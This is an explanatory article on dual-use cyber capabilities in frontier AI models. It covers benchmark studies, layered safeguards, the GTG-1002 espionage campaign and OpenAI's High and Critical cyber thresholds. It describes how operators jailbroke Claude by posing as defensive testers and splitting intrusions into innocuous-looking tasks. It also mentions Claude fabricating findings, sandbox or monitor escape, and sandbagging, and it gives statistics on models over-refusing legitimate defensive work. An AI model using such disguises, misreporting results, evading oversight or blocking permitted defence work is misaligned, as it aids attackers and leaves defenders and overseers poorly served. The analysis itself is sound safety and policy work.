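# Dual-use cyber capabilities in frontier language models and the "High" cyber-risk classification

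## Why cyber skill in an AI model serves attackers and defenders alike

Dual-use cyber capabilities are abilities of an AI model that help people both defend and attack computer systems. They include reading program code for flaws, writing code that triggers a flaw, and working through an unfamiliar network towards some goal. Whether these abilities cause harm depends on who uses them and with what permission. A hospital's security team and a gang planning to extort the hospital would ask a chatbot many of the same questions.

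By 2026 the companies that build the most capable ("frontier") language models had begun to restrict who may use the models' cyber skills and for what. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, rates these skills against two thresholds, High and Critical, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has its own rules. Because of the way security work is done, a safeguard that keeps help from attackers usually keeps some of it from defenders too.

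### From a bug to a fix

A public library's website might let members log in to see their loans, with a different number in the web address for each member's page. If the site checks that a visitor has logged in but not that the page belongs to that visitor, any member can read a stranger's loans by changing the number. This is a vulnerability, a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do what the system should forbid. It is also a zero-day as long as the site's maintainers don't know about it and so have no fix.

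To confirm a suspected flaw, someone opens two test accounts and shows that one can see the other's page. Security researchers call this a proof of concept. An exploit uses the vulnerability to gain actual access or cause damage; here it might be a short program that copies every member's record. The fix, or patch, is a few lines of code that add the missing check. Other libraries that run the same software stay exposed until they install the patch, and attackers can study it to learn where the flaw was.

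The library may have paid someone to find the bug in a penetration test, an attack that a system's owner orders, within agreed limits, to learn where the system is weak. The library's site was easy to break into. A hardened target has current patches, accounts that can reach only what they need, and staff who watch for odd behaviour. One forgotten check seldom lets an intruder into such a system, and they usually have to combine several flaws.

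The hired tester and the intruder do the same work up to the proof of concept. Both study how the site behaves, guess which check is missing, and need to confirm the guess, because many suspected flaws turn out to be harmless. But the tester has the library's permission, stops at the two test accounts, and tells the maintainers privately so they can fix the site before anyone publishes the details (a practice called disclosure). The intruder tells no one and goes on to the members' records.

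*CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) tests ten models on each of these stages separately, using 430 tasks with vulnerable software. The models are asked to analyse the flaw, write a proof of concept and write an exploit. One example is a 2016 flaw in PHP, a programming language common on web servers. The analysis explains that poor error handling can make PHP write outside its allotted memory, the proof of concept makes PHP crash, and a public exploit gives its user remote control of the server.

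Proofs of concept, the middle stage, are hard to classify because some only show that a bug exists and others are effectively attacks. Three security experts therefore scored each one from 1 (the flaw is reachable) to 4 (the code achieves the unauthorised goal, or needs only a trivial change to do so), and the researchers counted scores of 3 and 4 as risky. To check the scale, they gave finished proofs of concept to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and asked for exploits. With a level-4 proof the model succeeded on 26 of 27 tasks, against 15 without it; at level 3 the gain was smaller, from 14 to 17 of 24. The scale therefore does reflect how much a proof helps an attacker, but any two experts gave the same score only 52.5% of the time, and in more than one comparison in six they disagreed on whether a proof was safe or risky. An automatic filter that has to make this judgement instantly will also misclassify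 some proofs.

### What the wording of a request can show

A model can judge some things from the text of a request alone, including how much the requested work would contribute to an attack. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, grade versions of a request to scan a private codebase on this measure. Looking for syntax errors contributes nothing. Looking for common security vulnerabilities contributes a little, since an intruder would want the list as much as the owner would. Adding an exploit for each vulnerability supplies a large component of an attack, and finding live targets and running the exploits on them amounts to nearly all of one. A model can also estimate how much harm the action could do, how much expertise it takes, how much it would help a defender and how often honest users ask for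 it.

Linder and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI security company Irregular, argue that nobody can reliably deduce a user's purpose from a request alone. They gave three frontier models two requests for identical actions with different opening words. All three models refused one and complied with the other, so an attacker who learns this will use the opening that works.

Models can refuse legitimate users more often when those users say they are authorised. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) collected 2,390 prompts from a US student competition in which teams defend live systems against professional attackers. All the prompts were for defensive work, and the models refused 12.2% of them. They refused 21.8% of the prompts in which students stated their authorisation, for instance by saying that they were on the defending team, and 11.6% of the rest. Students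 may have explained themselves more on harder tasks, which would account for some of that gap, but when the researchers removed the statements from the same prompts, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. The models dated from 2024, so the exact rates are out of date.

Newer models have the same underlying problem. On a 50-task subset, Saebo and colleagues began their requests with ordinary explanations. When they said the work was a lab assignment, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 became stricter with safe requests, accepting 37.0% of them instead of 53.4%. The same explanation made OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra more lenient with risky requests, and it refused 20.8% of them instead of 54.5%.

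Campbell and colleagues want models to weigh intent and authorisation, while Linder and colleagues would set stated intent aside and judge the technical content. The second position seems sounder for an anonymous chat, where anyone can claim to have permission. But judging the content cannot distinguish the tester from the intruder in the library case, because both want the same proof. Permission depends on a contract between people, so a developer who wants to rely on it has to check it outside the conversation.

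### How testers measure cyber ability

A developer needs to know what a model can do before deciding what to restrict. The oldest way to test this is the capture-the-flag exercise (CTF), which comes from human competitions. The solver breaks into a prepared system and retrieves a hidden string. CTFs are easy to score because the string is either right or wrong. But the solver knows that a way in exists, the puzzle is usually small, and nobody is trying to detect the intrusion.

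A cyber range is an emulated network on which a model has to chain many steps together, moving from one machine to the next until it reaches a goal. This is closer to a real intrusion than a puzzle is, and it reveals when a model that solves puzzles well can't sustain a longer attack. The difficulty still depends on how the range was built. A range may have no active defenders, in which case success on it is little evidence that the model could stay unnoticed in a company that monitors its network.

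When a test uses a published vulnerability from real software, the model's training data may already include the flaw and a description of how to exploit it. For many tasks, Saebo and colleagues planted a random secret in the target and ran the model's finished program against both the vulnerable and patched versions. They gave credit only if the program recovered the secret from the vulnerable version and failed on the patched one. A model couldn't pass by repeating a memorised answer, but it could still use a memorised technique. The models also received a description of the flaw before writing a proof of concept or an exploit, so the scores don't measure whether they could find the flaw themselves. To see whether a model can find zero-days, a tester has to run it on current software and ask the maintainers whether the findings are real.

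Scores also depend on a model's willingness to attempt a task, not just its ability. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted only 37.6% of the safe requests in the full benchmark, the lowest share of any model, but it succeeded on 78.1% of those it accepted, compared with 60.3% for the older Opus 4.8. Counting its refusals as failures would badly understate its ability. A limit on computing effort can also understate ability, since a model that fails within the limit might succeed with a higher one.

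### Layers of protection

Developers combine several safeguards because they assume each will sometimes fail. Refusal training teaches the model to decline certain requests. A safety classifier is a separate AI system that screens requests and answers and flags, reroutes or blocks the risky ones. In account enforcement, staff and automated systems look for patterns of misuse over a longer period and ban the people responsible. Identity checks let verified defenders receive help that the developer withholds from everyone else.

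*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 of the accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It also describes filters that block requests for plainly prohibited work, such as writing ransomware, as they come in. Anthropic puts riskier dual-use work through a verification programme.

Most visible refusals now come from classifiers. Of the 5,614 refusals that Saebo and colleagues recorded from models available only through their developers' services, 99.5% came from the provider's filter or from an automatic switch to another model. Because the filter acts first, nobody can tell how often the models would have refused on their own. In 12 cases, the filter stopped the work only after the model had left a working proof of concept or exploit in its workspace.

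A classifier's recall is the share of harmful requests that it catches, and its precision is the share of flagged requests that are harmful. Suppose 10,000 security requests arrive, of which 100 are harmful, and the classifier flags 300, including 90 of the harmful ones. Its recall is 90 out of 100, or 90%. Its precision is 90 out of 300, or 30%, and 210 legitimate requests have been blocked. A stricter setting would catch some of the ten harmful requests that got through, but would normally block more legitimate ones as well.

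Precision also depends on how rare misuse is. If only 10 of the 10,000 requests were harmful and the classifier made errors at the same rates, it would catch 9 of them and wrongly flag about 212 harmless requests, for a precision of roughly 4%. Precision would be lower only because there would be far more harmless requests for each harmful one.

For security professionals, low precision means over-blocking, the refusal or interruption of legitimate work because it resembles misuse. Five of the seven closed models that Saebo and colleagues tested refused every risky request, which is perfect recall, but also refused between 28% and 62% of the safe ones. The best of them, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, blocked 865 requests, of which 703 were risky, a precision of about 81%. Its precision would be lower on an ordinary service, because more than half of the benchmark's requests are risky, a larger share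 than any such service receives. The researchers also calculated how well a crude rule would do if it allowed all analysis and refused everything else, regardless of how dangerous a particular proof of concept was. On their combined measure (the share of safe requests accepted plus the share of risky ones refused, minus one), the rule would score 0.733, slightly above Astra's 0.724.

Models that block too many cyber requests can hinder defenders in an emergency. Saebo and colleagues recount that after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026, frontier models refused to help Hugging Face's responders with critical defensive work. The responders switched to open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify.

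Attackers can get around a model's refusals with a jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets past its safeguards. Many jailbreaks work on one request and fail on the next, but a universal jailbreak works across a whole class of harmful requests. Universal jailbreaks worry developers more because every attacker who learns of one can use it.

### The GTG-1002 campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in Claude Code, its tool for having Claude write and run programs. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, November 2025) attributes the activity to a group that the company calls GTG-1002 and believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. According to the report, the group used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got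 into a handful of them.

The operators claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and told Claude that it was helping with defensive testing. They also built a framework that split each intrusion into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate, so that Claude was not given the whole plan. Anthropic calls this a jailbreak.

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Humans chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points per campaign, such as the move from reconnaissance to active intrusion. Claude also made false claims, such as reporting credentials that did not work and presenting public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check its output.

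Outside experts were divided. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* quotes the researcher Kevin Beaumont, who criticised Anthropic for not publishing indicators of compromise, the technical traces that would help other organisations check whether the same intruders had breached their systems. He added that defenders could already detect the off-the-shelf techniques used. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic for coming forward but asked which tasks AI had really accelerated and which ordinary tools could have handled. Tiffany Saade of Cisco found it odd that Chinese state hackers would choose an American model whose maker was likely to catch them. In the BBC's *AI firm claims Chinese spies used its tech to automate cyber attacks*, Martin Zugec of the security firm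 Bitdefender objected to bold claims without verifiable evidence. The Chinese embassy in Washington denied involvement.

The 80 to 90% figure is Anthropic's own estimate, based on the volume and pace of requests, and it describes tactical work. Jacob Klein, who leads threat intelligence at Anthropic, told CyberScoop that humans built the framework, which was the hardest part. He thought the campaign would have taken a team of about ten without the model, and called it "not fully automatic or fully agentic". A day after publication, Anthropic corrected its summary, which had claimed thousands of requests per second. The peak was thousands of requests in total, often several per second. The model clearly saved the operators labour, but outsiders cannot work out how much.

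These doubts apply much less to the disguise, which is what matters for designing safeguards. Claude's refusal training did not stop the operators. Anthropic eventually noticed their sustained activity and banned their accounts. Linder and colleagues cite the case as a limit of their own framework, because a developer who judges requests one at a time can miss an attack that someone has split into harmless-looking pieces. GTG-1002 stood out for how it chained ordinary steps together, not for its range of techniques. Guru and colleagues counted 30, about as many as for dozens of accounts they rated medium-risk.

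Others have since adopted the method. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, Anthropic reported finding the same way of operating in every class of attacker it had investigated, from state services to lone individuals. This time the company published indicators of compromise, as Martin (2026) noted in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*. It gave no broader figures on the scale of the misuse it detects, so the case studies do not show how common such campaigns have become.

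## How developers define a dangerous level of cyber capability

An investigation like the one into GTG-1002 starts after someone has misused a model. To act earlier, several frontier developers have adopted capability thresholds, which are predefined levels of ability at which a developer must apply specified safeguards. A model can cross such a threshold before anyone outside the company has used it.

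The High and Critical ratings come from the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published on 15 April 2025. How a model is rated depends heavily on the exact wording of a few lines in the framework.

### The harms OpenAI set out to prevent

OpenAI's framework covers only severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Most cybercrime is far smaller. A gang that extorted one hospital could do terrible damage and still fall far below this threshold, and OpenAI leaves such cases to its other safety measures. OpenAI says it set the threshold high so that the gravest risks would get attention in proportion to their size.

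OpenAI "tracks" a capability, which means measuring it for each covered release and preparing safeguards, when the risk meets five criteria:

- Plausible: someone can trace a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely follow the potential for that harm.
- Severe: a believable threat scenario ends in harm on the scale defined above.
- Net new: without frontier AI, nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale, at that cost or with that kind of attacker, using tools such as those available in 2021.
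- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to prevent it once the outcome has occurred.

Three categories currently qualify: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The "net new" criterion matters a great deal for cybersecurity because criminals were breaking into hospitals long before 2021. A model that helped with one more break-in would add nothing new, but one that let a small group run thousands at once would meet the criterion, which covers scale and cost. The last criterion fits cybersecurity less neatly, since victims can often restore their systems from backups, and OpenAI doesn't explain how cyberattacks meet it.

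### The High threshold

Under OpenAI's definition, a model reaches High in cybersecurity when it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It can do this by automating either end-to-end operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities".

A bottleneck is whatever limits how much attackers can do, often a shortage of skilled people. An end-to-end operation runs from the first look at a target to the final goal, such as copying a company's customer records. A company that installs patches and monitors its network would probably count as a reasonably hardened target, but the public library with the forgotten check would hardly qualify. The wording on vulnerabilities covers a model that can't carry out a whole intrusion but can produce working exploits for software that people use. OpenAI defines neither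 "reasonably hardened" nor "operationally relevant", so applying either term requires judgement.

At this level, OpenAI's main concern is that a model could automate existing kinds of attack, which may make them much more common and shift the balance between attackers and defenders. OpenAI is also concerned that a model that can work alone for long periods might get past its sandbox (the isolated environment in which a developer runs it) or the software that monitors it. The company could then lose its ability to track every other risk.

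When OpenAI rates a model High, it must apply security controls that include strict limits on which employees can access the model, constant monitoring and independent audits. Anyone who stole the model could run it without OpenAI's safeguards. Before releasing the model externally, OpenAI must also have safeguards against misuse that meet its High standard. It also commits to contributing to better tools and policies for cyber defence.

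For large-scale internal use, OpenAI requires safeguards against misalignment, in which a model acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it. Cybersecurity is the only tracked category in which a High rating triggers this requirement. A legal dispute later arose over the requirement's scope.

OpenAI can still release a model it rates High to the public. The company states that reducing risk generally doesn't require reducing capability, so a model can keep its hacking skill if the safeguards around it are good enough.

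### The Critical threshold

A model reaches Critical if it meets either of two criteria. The first is that it can use tools to find and develop working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" in many hardened, critical real-world systems without human intervention. The second is that it can devise and carry out a new strategy for attacking hardened targets from beginning to end, given only a high-level goal.

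The conditions for Critical are much harder to meet than those for High. A known vulnerability that some companies have neglected to patch would not count as a zero-day, and a single remarkable exploit would not cover "many" systems. The model must also invent the attack strategy as well as execute it. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes High as amplifying existing pathways to severe harm and Critical as opening unprecedented ones. OpenAI envisions a single actor using methods that defenders have never seen to break into military systems, industrial systems or OpenAI's own infrastructure.

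OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) repeats the official conditions for the threshold but also explains them more loosely, as exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". A model that needed a person's help twice in a long operation would fit that description, but it would not have worked without human intervention. The classification of a borderline model could therefore depend on how strictly OpenAI reads the official conditions.

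A Critical rating restricts a model's development as well as its release. OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. It must then have safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk during development, even if it never plans to release the model.

Version 2 contains no Critical standard. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it had no models at that level and expected to update the framework before it had one. But when it gave its first Critical rating in September 2026, to GPT-6 Astra, it described the necessary protections in a blog post and judged them sufficient under the existing framework. That may satisfy the halt rule, which requires OpenAI to specify a standard but not to publish it in a particular document or get outside approval. Even so, OpenAI worked out what Critical required when it already had a Critical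 model, which the planned update was supposed to avoid.

### How a model gets its rating

OpenAI tests every frontier model it plans to release externally. Its framework also covers agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) that substantially advance the state of the art, even if only employees use them. An existing model needs new reports if its old ones no longer apply, for example because OpenAI lets customers train it further or releases its weights (the parameters that determine how it behaves).

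The tests should approximate the most that a capable attacker could get out of the model. OpenAI therefore uses the highest settings, the best available supporting software and, if necessary, a variant that almost never refuses. This avoids the problem Saebo and colleagues had with Claude Opus 5.5, whose refusals would have hidden much of its ability. OpenAI also plans for sandbagging, in which a model performs differently in tests than in real use. If OpenAI can't draw out the model's full ability, it can assume a cautious upper bound. Even a good result counts only as a lower bound, because users may later find better ways of running the model.

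Most of the testing is automated. Before testing, OpenAI picks scores, called indicative thresholds, that would suggest a model may have reached a capability threshold. It can follow up with "deep dives," such as attempts by human experts to break the safeguards or studies by outside evaluators. The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders from across the company. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for more research.

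The group weighs all the available evidence, including how reliable the tests are, rather than relying on scores alone. This makes sense for cybersecurity because a model may have seen a test's vulnerabilities in training, or may have attacked a simulated network with no defenders. But it also means outsiders can't work out a model's rating from its scores. The framework gives no indicative thresholds for cyber tests, and its only worked example of an evaluation is about biological weapons.

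### What "sufficiently minimize" means

Before OpenAI can release a High model, its safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. To judge this, OpenAI lists the plausible ways the harm could happen, matches each with safeguards, and decides how to measure each safeguard's effectiveness and what level it must reach. A Safeguards Report covers the findings, any remaining risk, and any weaknesses in the evidence.

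OpenAI can make three kinds of claim about its safeguards against malicious users. It can claim robustness, meaning that these users can't get dangerous help because the model refuses and withstands jailbreaks. It can claim that its monitoring will catch people who get help before they cause harm on an unacceptable scale. Or it can claim that the people with access are trustworthy, for instance because it has checked their identities. At least one of these claims must cover each plausible known route to severe harm.

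OpenAI mentions several kinds of evidence that could support the claims, including the effort expert testers need to find a jailbreak, the precision and recall of its detection systems, and the time it takes to block a newly discovered jailbreak. It also suggests measuring how many accounts a tester can create without being detected, since a banned attacker may come back under another name.

OpenAI publishes no pass mark for any of these, and it calls its lists illustrative. If testers got past the safeguards on one harmful request in fifty, the framework alone would not determine whether OpenAI could release the model. The decision would depend on what the successful requests produced, how quickly staff could ban the attacker and how much the Safety Advisory Group trusted the tests. The group also considers what comparable models from other companies already make possible. A separate clause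 lets OpenAI lower its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an early critique of version 2, praises the framework's clearer account of how tests and safeguards fit together. But the critique concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because the sections on safeguards generally do not state a level of assurance. That seems right about the release standard. OpenAI has committed to a procedure, with reports, reviewers and categories of evidence, but remains free to decide when the result is good enough. A fixed number might have been worse in some ways, since a single percentage can't capture how much damage the requests that safeguards miss would do. OpenAI could still have set a minimum for particular tests and left the rest to judgement.

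### Who makes the decision

The Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but OpenAI Leadership makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. The framework defines Leadership as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Leadership also appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can act without the group's participation. OpenAI says the group cannot "filibuster", or delay a decision by withholding its recommendation.

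The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board sits above the company's leadership. It can review decisions and demand reports, and the board may reverse a decision if necessary. This is the only check in the procedure that is independent of the chief executive. Outside evaluators have a smaller role because OpenAI brings them in only when it judges that a release warrants it and suitable testers are available. Employees can report suspected violations and request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation.

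OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its tests, its results in each tracked category and its reasons for releasing a model. For models above High, it also promises information about the safeguards. It may shorten or redact any of this material to protect safety or intellectual property, and readers depend on the company for the evidence behind its conclusions.

In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, the staff behind this procedure, in July. OpenAI denied this and said that the team remained, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). Even if the report is correct, it does not mean that the formal review has ended, because the Safety Advisory Group is a separate body. But the group can only judge the evidence that other staff prepare, and the framework sets no minimum number of people for that work.

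### From version 1 to the announced rewrite

OpenAI published the first version, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, on 18 December 2023. It graded risks as low, medium, High or Critical. Version 2 dropped the lower two levels because, OpenAI said, they had played no operational part in its preparedness work. It also introduced the five criteria and the separate reports on capabilities and safeguards.

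OpenAI also changed how it checks its safeguards. It used to rerun the capability tests on the model with safeguards in place. It now calls that approach flawed and assesses each safeguard separately, because a model that refuses every question in a standard cybersecurity test may still help an attacker who disguises a harmful request.

OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked categories in version 2. It argued that the risks from persuasion didn't meet the new criteria and moved them to its other policies. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found that argument unpersuasive. He also reported that OpenAI's o3 model, evaluating the argument, had recommended restoring persuasion at least as a research category, which OpenAI studies without setting thresholds. The change also affects cybersecurity, because attackers often gain access by deceiving an employee. OpenAI mentions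 such deception under long-range autonomy, a research category, but not in its cyber thresholds.

In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it complies with new legal requirements, including California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Like the Preparedness Framework, it covers cyber offence, but the two may define catastrophic risk differently. OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach, so the High and Critical thresholds stayed in force.

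Three months later, OpenAI announced a larger change. By then its models had broken into Hugging Face, and Astra's test results were approaching Critical. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) said that the company needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". OpenAI planned to bring together its safeguards for training and deployment. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* described this as a rewrite of the company's core security document, much of which dates from 2023.

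OpenAI does not appear to have published version 3 of its safety framework by late November 2026. That month, it rated another model, GPT-6 Cyber, Critical under the framework, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating*. On 18 November, it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes protections at three stages: containing models during research, monitoring them when employees use them, and guarding against misuse after release. By then, OpenAI's practices had moved well beyond the framework's 2025 text, which focuses mainly on release.

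### Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* on 17 April 2026. The framework's thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, do not correspond to OpenAI's Critical rating. Under the 2025 edition, a model reached the cyber level if it gave enough "uplift", or added help, with high-impact cyberattacks to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. A model can meet that test while a human attacker still does much of the work.

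Google DeepMind (2025) describes "early-warning evaluations", which test whether a model is approaching a critical level, as the core of its risk assessment. Safety and security measures begin before a model reaches that level. A model that passes an alert threshold needs closer study but has not necessarily reached the critical level. Google reported this intermediate result for cyber uplift with both Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro in 2025. Google can use the alert to disclose that a model has come close, whereas OpenAI's scale has had no public step below High since version 2 removed the lower levels.

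Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework added a governance section and, in some domains, Tracked Capability Levels. The analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the new levels and the stronger security standard, but finds the governance section thin and criticizes the framework for still relying on internal judgement with little external accountability. OpenAI describes in more detail who may overrule whom, but it also makes these decisions internally.

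The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had no formal cyber threshold. They set thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for automated AI research, and listed cyber operations as a capability under investigation. Anthropic committed to test models for cyber ability and to consider restricting access to highly capable ones, but the policy did not specify a test result that would require restrictions.

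Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 was closer to OpenAI's approach and also influenced OpenAI's five criteria. It listed catastrophic cyber outcomes, including the automated compromise of a well-defended corporate network and the automated discovery and exploitation of critical zero-days in popular software. Meta rated a model High if the model gave significant uplift towards such an outcome, and Critical if the model uniquely enabled one. xAI's 2025 framework relied more on a model's behaviour, and required the model to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted requests before release. Such a limit measures how well the safeguards work, but gives little indication of how dangerous the model would be without them.

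| Developer and level | Cyber trigger | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | The model removes bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, for instance by automating whole attacks or the search for useful vulnerabilities | Security controls, misuse safeguards before external release, and misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use |
| OpenAI, Critical | The model exploits zero-days in many hardened critical systems, or runs novel attacks on hardened targets, without human direction | A halt to development until OpenAI specifies adequate standards, then safeguards during development |
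| Google DeepMind, Critical Capability Level (2025 wording) | The model gives enough uplift in high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | The most rigorous governance and mitigation, with some measures starting earlier |
| Meta, High (2025) | The model gives significant uplift towards a listed catastrophic outcome | No release, and access for a core research team only |
| Meta, Critical (2025) | The model uniquely enables a listed catastrophic outcome | A halt to development |
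| Anthropic (2025) | No formal threshold | Testing, and possible limits on access |

### Whether "automating" sets the bar too late

Google's and Meta's wording points to a possible weakness in OpenAI's. A model could greatly help human attackers long before it automated anything from end to end. It might explain an unfamiliar network, repair a broken exploit or let a beginner do work that used to take an expert. If OpenAI waited for full automation, that help could reach attackers without the safeguards that a High rating requires.

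GTG-1002 is a useful test case, although it involved Claude rather than an OpenAI model. People still chose the targets and made the main decisions, so on a strict reading this was not end-to-end automation. But if Klein was right that the campaign would otherwise have taken a whole team, the model had eased a shortage of skilled labour. Two careful reviewers could rate such a model differently, depending on whether they focused on the word "automating" or "bottlenecks".

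The word "including" in the definition supports the broader reading. A High model removes bottlenecks, "including" by automating operations or vulnerability work, so automation may be an example and not a requirement. A model that let novices do an expert's work could then qualify even if a person still had to take part. But OpenAI doesn't say it reads the sentence this way, and its descriptions of the risk also centre on automation and volume.

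The same framework defines High differently for biology, where a model reaches it by giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools they had in 2021. OpenAI could have written a similar threshold for novice hackers. In version 1, the medium cyber level covered models that made human operators markedly more productive. This was OpenAI's clearest statement about human attackers who work faster with a model's help, and it was lost when OpenAI removed the medium level.

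The Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that leading AI labs support, advises companies to identify the stages at which an attack would need AI or gain a significant advantage from it. Companies may look for bottlenecks where a model could give an attacker meaningful uplift. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) was the Forum's first report on a single area of risk.

Automation has some advantages over uplift as the test. To measure uplift properly, researchers would have to compare attackers working with and without the model, and the result would depend on how skilled those attackers were. They can test automation repeatedly by letting the model work alone on a cyber range. Ordinary programming help also makes attackers faster, so a low threshold for uplift might cover nearly every good coding model and block a great deal of defensive work. Automation also fits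 better with OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which includes hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Faster work by one criminal group is unlikely to cause that much damage, but the same attack repeated automatically against thousands of companies might.

These arguments justify making automation a large part of the definition, but not leaving unclear how much automation is required. OpenAI could keep its existing tests and specify how much human help an "automated" operation may include, or how often the model must succeed. It could also add an alert level for human uplift, which would prompt closer study without imposing every High safeguard.

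How late the threshold takes effect also depends on how OpenAI applies it. The company commits to starting work on safeguards once a model appears likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal finding. In *Strengthening cyber resilience*, OpenAI said it expected misuse to be viable with any frontier model in the industry, and announced a council to advise on the boundary between useful capability and potential misuse. In February 2026, it began treating GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity without having shown that the model met the definition.

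## GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model treated as High in cybersecurity

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes and runs software, to paying ChatGPT customers. It was the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI said it could no longer rule out that the model met the definition of High, but did not claim to have shown that it did.

### The approach to the threshold in 2025

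GPT-5 scored 27% on OpenAI's capture-the-flag challenges in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. Much of the improvement came from the newer model's ability to work for longer. A language model can only take in a limited amount of text at once (its context window), and security tools print long logs that soon fill it. OpenAI trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in "compaction", which lets it carry on coherently from one context window to the next. It could use up to ten windows in the tests, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025).

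Irregular, an AI security company, saw no such jump. On its own challenges, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max did about as well as GPT-5 or slightly worse. It solved 9 of 17 medium challenges and none of the 6 hard ones, while GPT-5 had solved 11 medium challenges and 1 hard one. Irregular had too little time to make full use of compaction, which may explain much of the disagreement. It concluded that its results did not suggest the model could automate attacks on reasonably hardened targets.

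OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also decided against a High rating. But it asked for harder tests, faster work on safeguards and more effort to bring out the models' full ability in external tests. It suggested that OpenAI look for ways to evaluate cyber harm beyond the two routes in the framework.

On 10 December 2025, OpenAI announced in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* that it was planning and evaluating "as though each new model could reach 'High'". It described a High model as one that can develop zero-day exploits against well-defended systems or "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions. The second criterion is looser than the framework's wording, since a model can assist an intrusion without automating it.

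Fouad Matin of OpenAI said in Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* that the models' ability to work for extended periods had led OpenAI to warn of the risk. He thought attacks that rely on such persistence were easier to stop: "In any defended environment this would be caught pretty easily".

Eight days after the announcement, OpenAI released GPT-5.2-Codex and rated it below High. The model had the best results yet on professional-level CTFs, but OpenAI found it too inconsistent. It succeeded 87% of the time on CVE-Bench. In discussing that test, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) argued that a consistent pattern of mistakes, even occasional ones, is incompatible with cyber operations at scale.

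### From three skills to "cannot rule out"

OpenAI studied past cyber incidents that caused severe harm and concluded that each required attackers to discover advanced exploits that work on systems people use, carry out an attack from beginning to end, and operate consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid discovery. It tests exploit discovery on professional CTFs, end-to-end attacks on a cyber range, and consistency on CVE-Bench. Each test has a canary threshold, and if a model scores above it, OpenAI can no longer rule out that the model is High.

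A model that is High has all three skills and will therefore pass all three tests, so a model that fails any of them is not High. A model that passes them all may still not be High, because the tests are easier than the operations they stand for. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) called excelling on all three tests "necessary but not sufficient". GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass every threshold, so OpenAI lost its reason for saying that the model was not High, but the results did not prove that it was. OpenAI later applied the same reasoning to GPT-6 Astra and the Critical threshold.

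The weakest step is the claim that a High model needs all three skills. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can qualify by automating either whole attacks or the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities, and a model might do the second without the first. OpenAI supports the claim with its study of past incidents, but it doesn't list the incidents, and they show what attackers needed before such models existed. A criminal group that already knows how to run an intrusion might want only exploits from a model. Under OpenAI's reasoning, that model's failure on the cyber range would still be evidence against High, though the Safety Advisory Group could overrule that reasoning based on other evidence.

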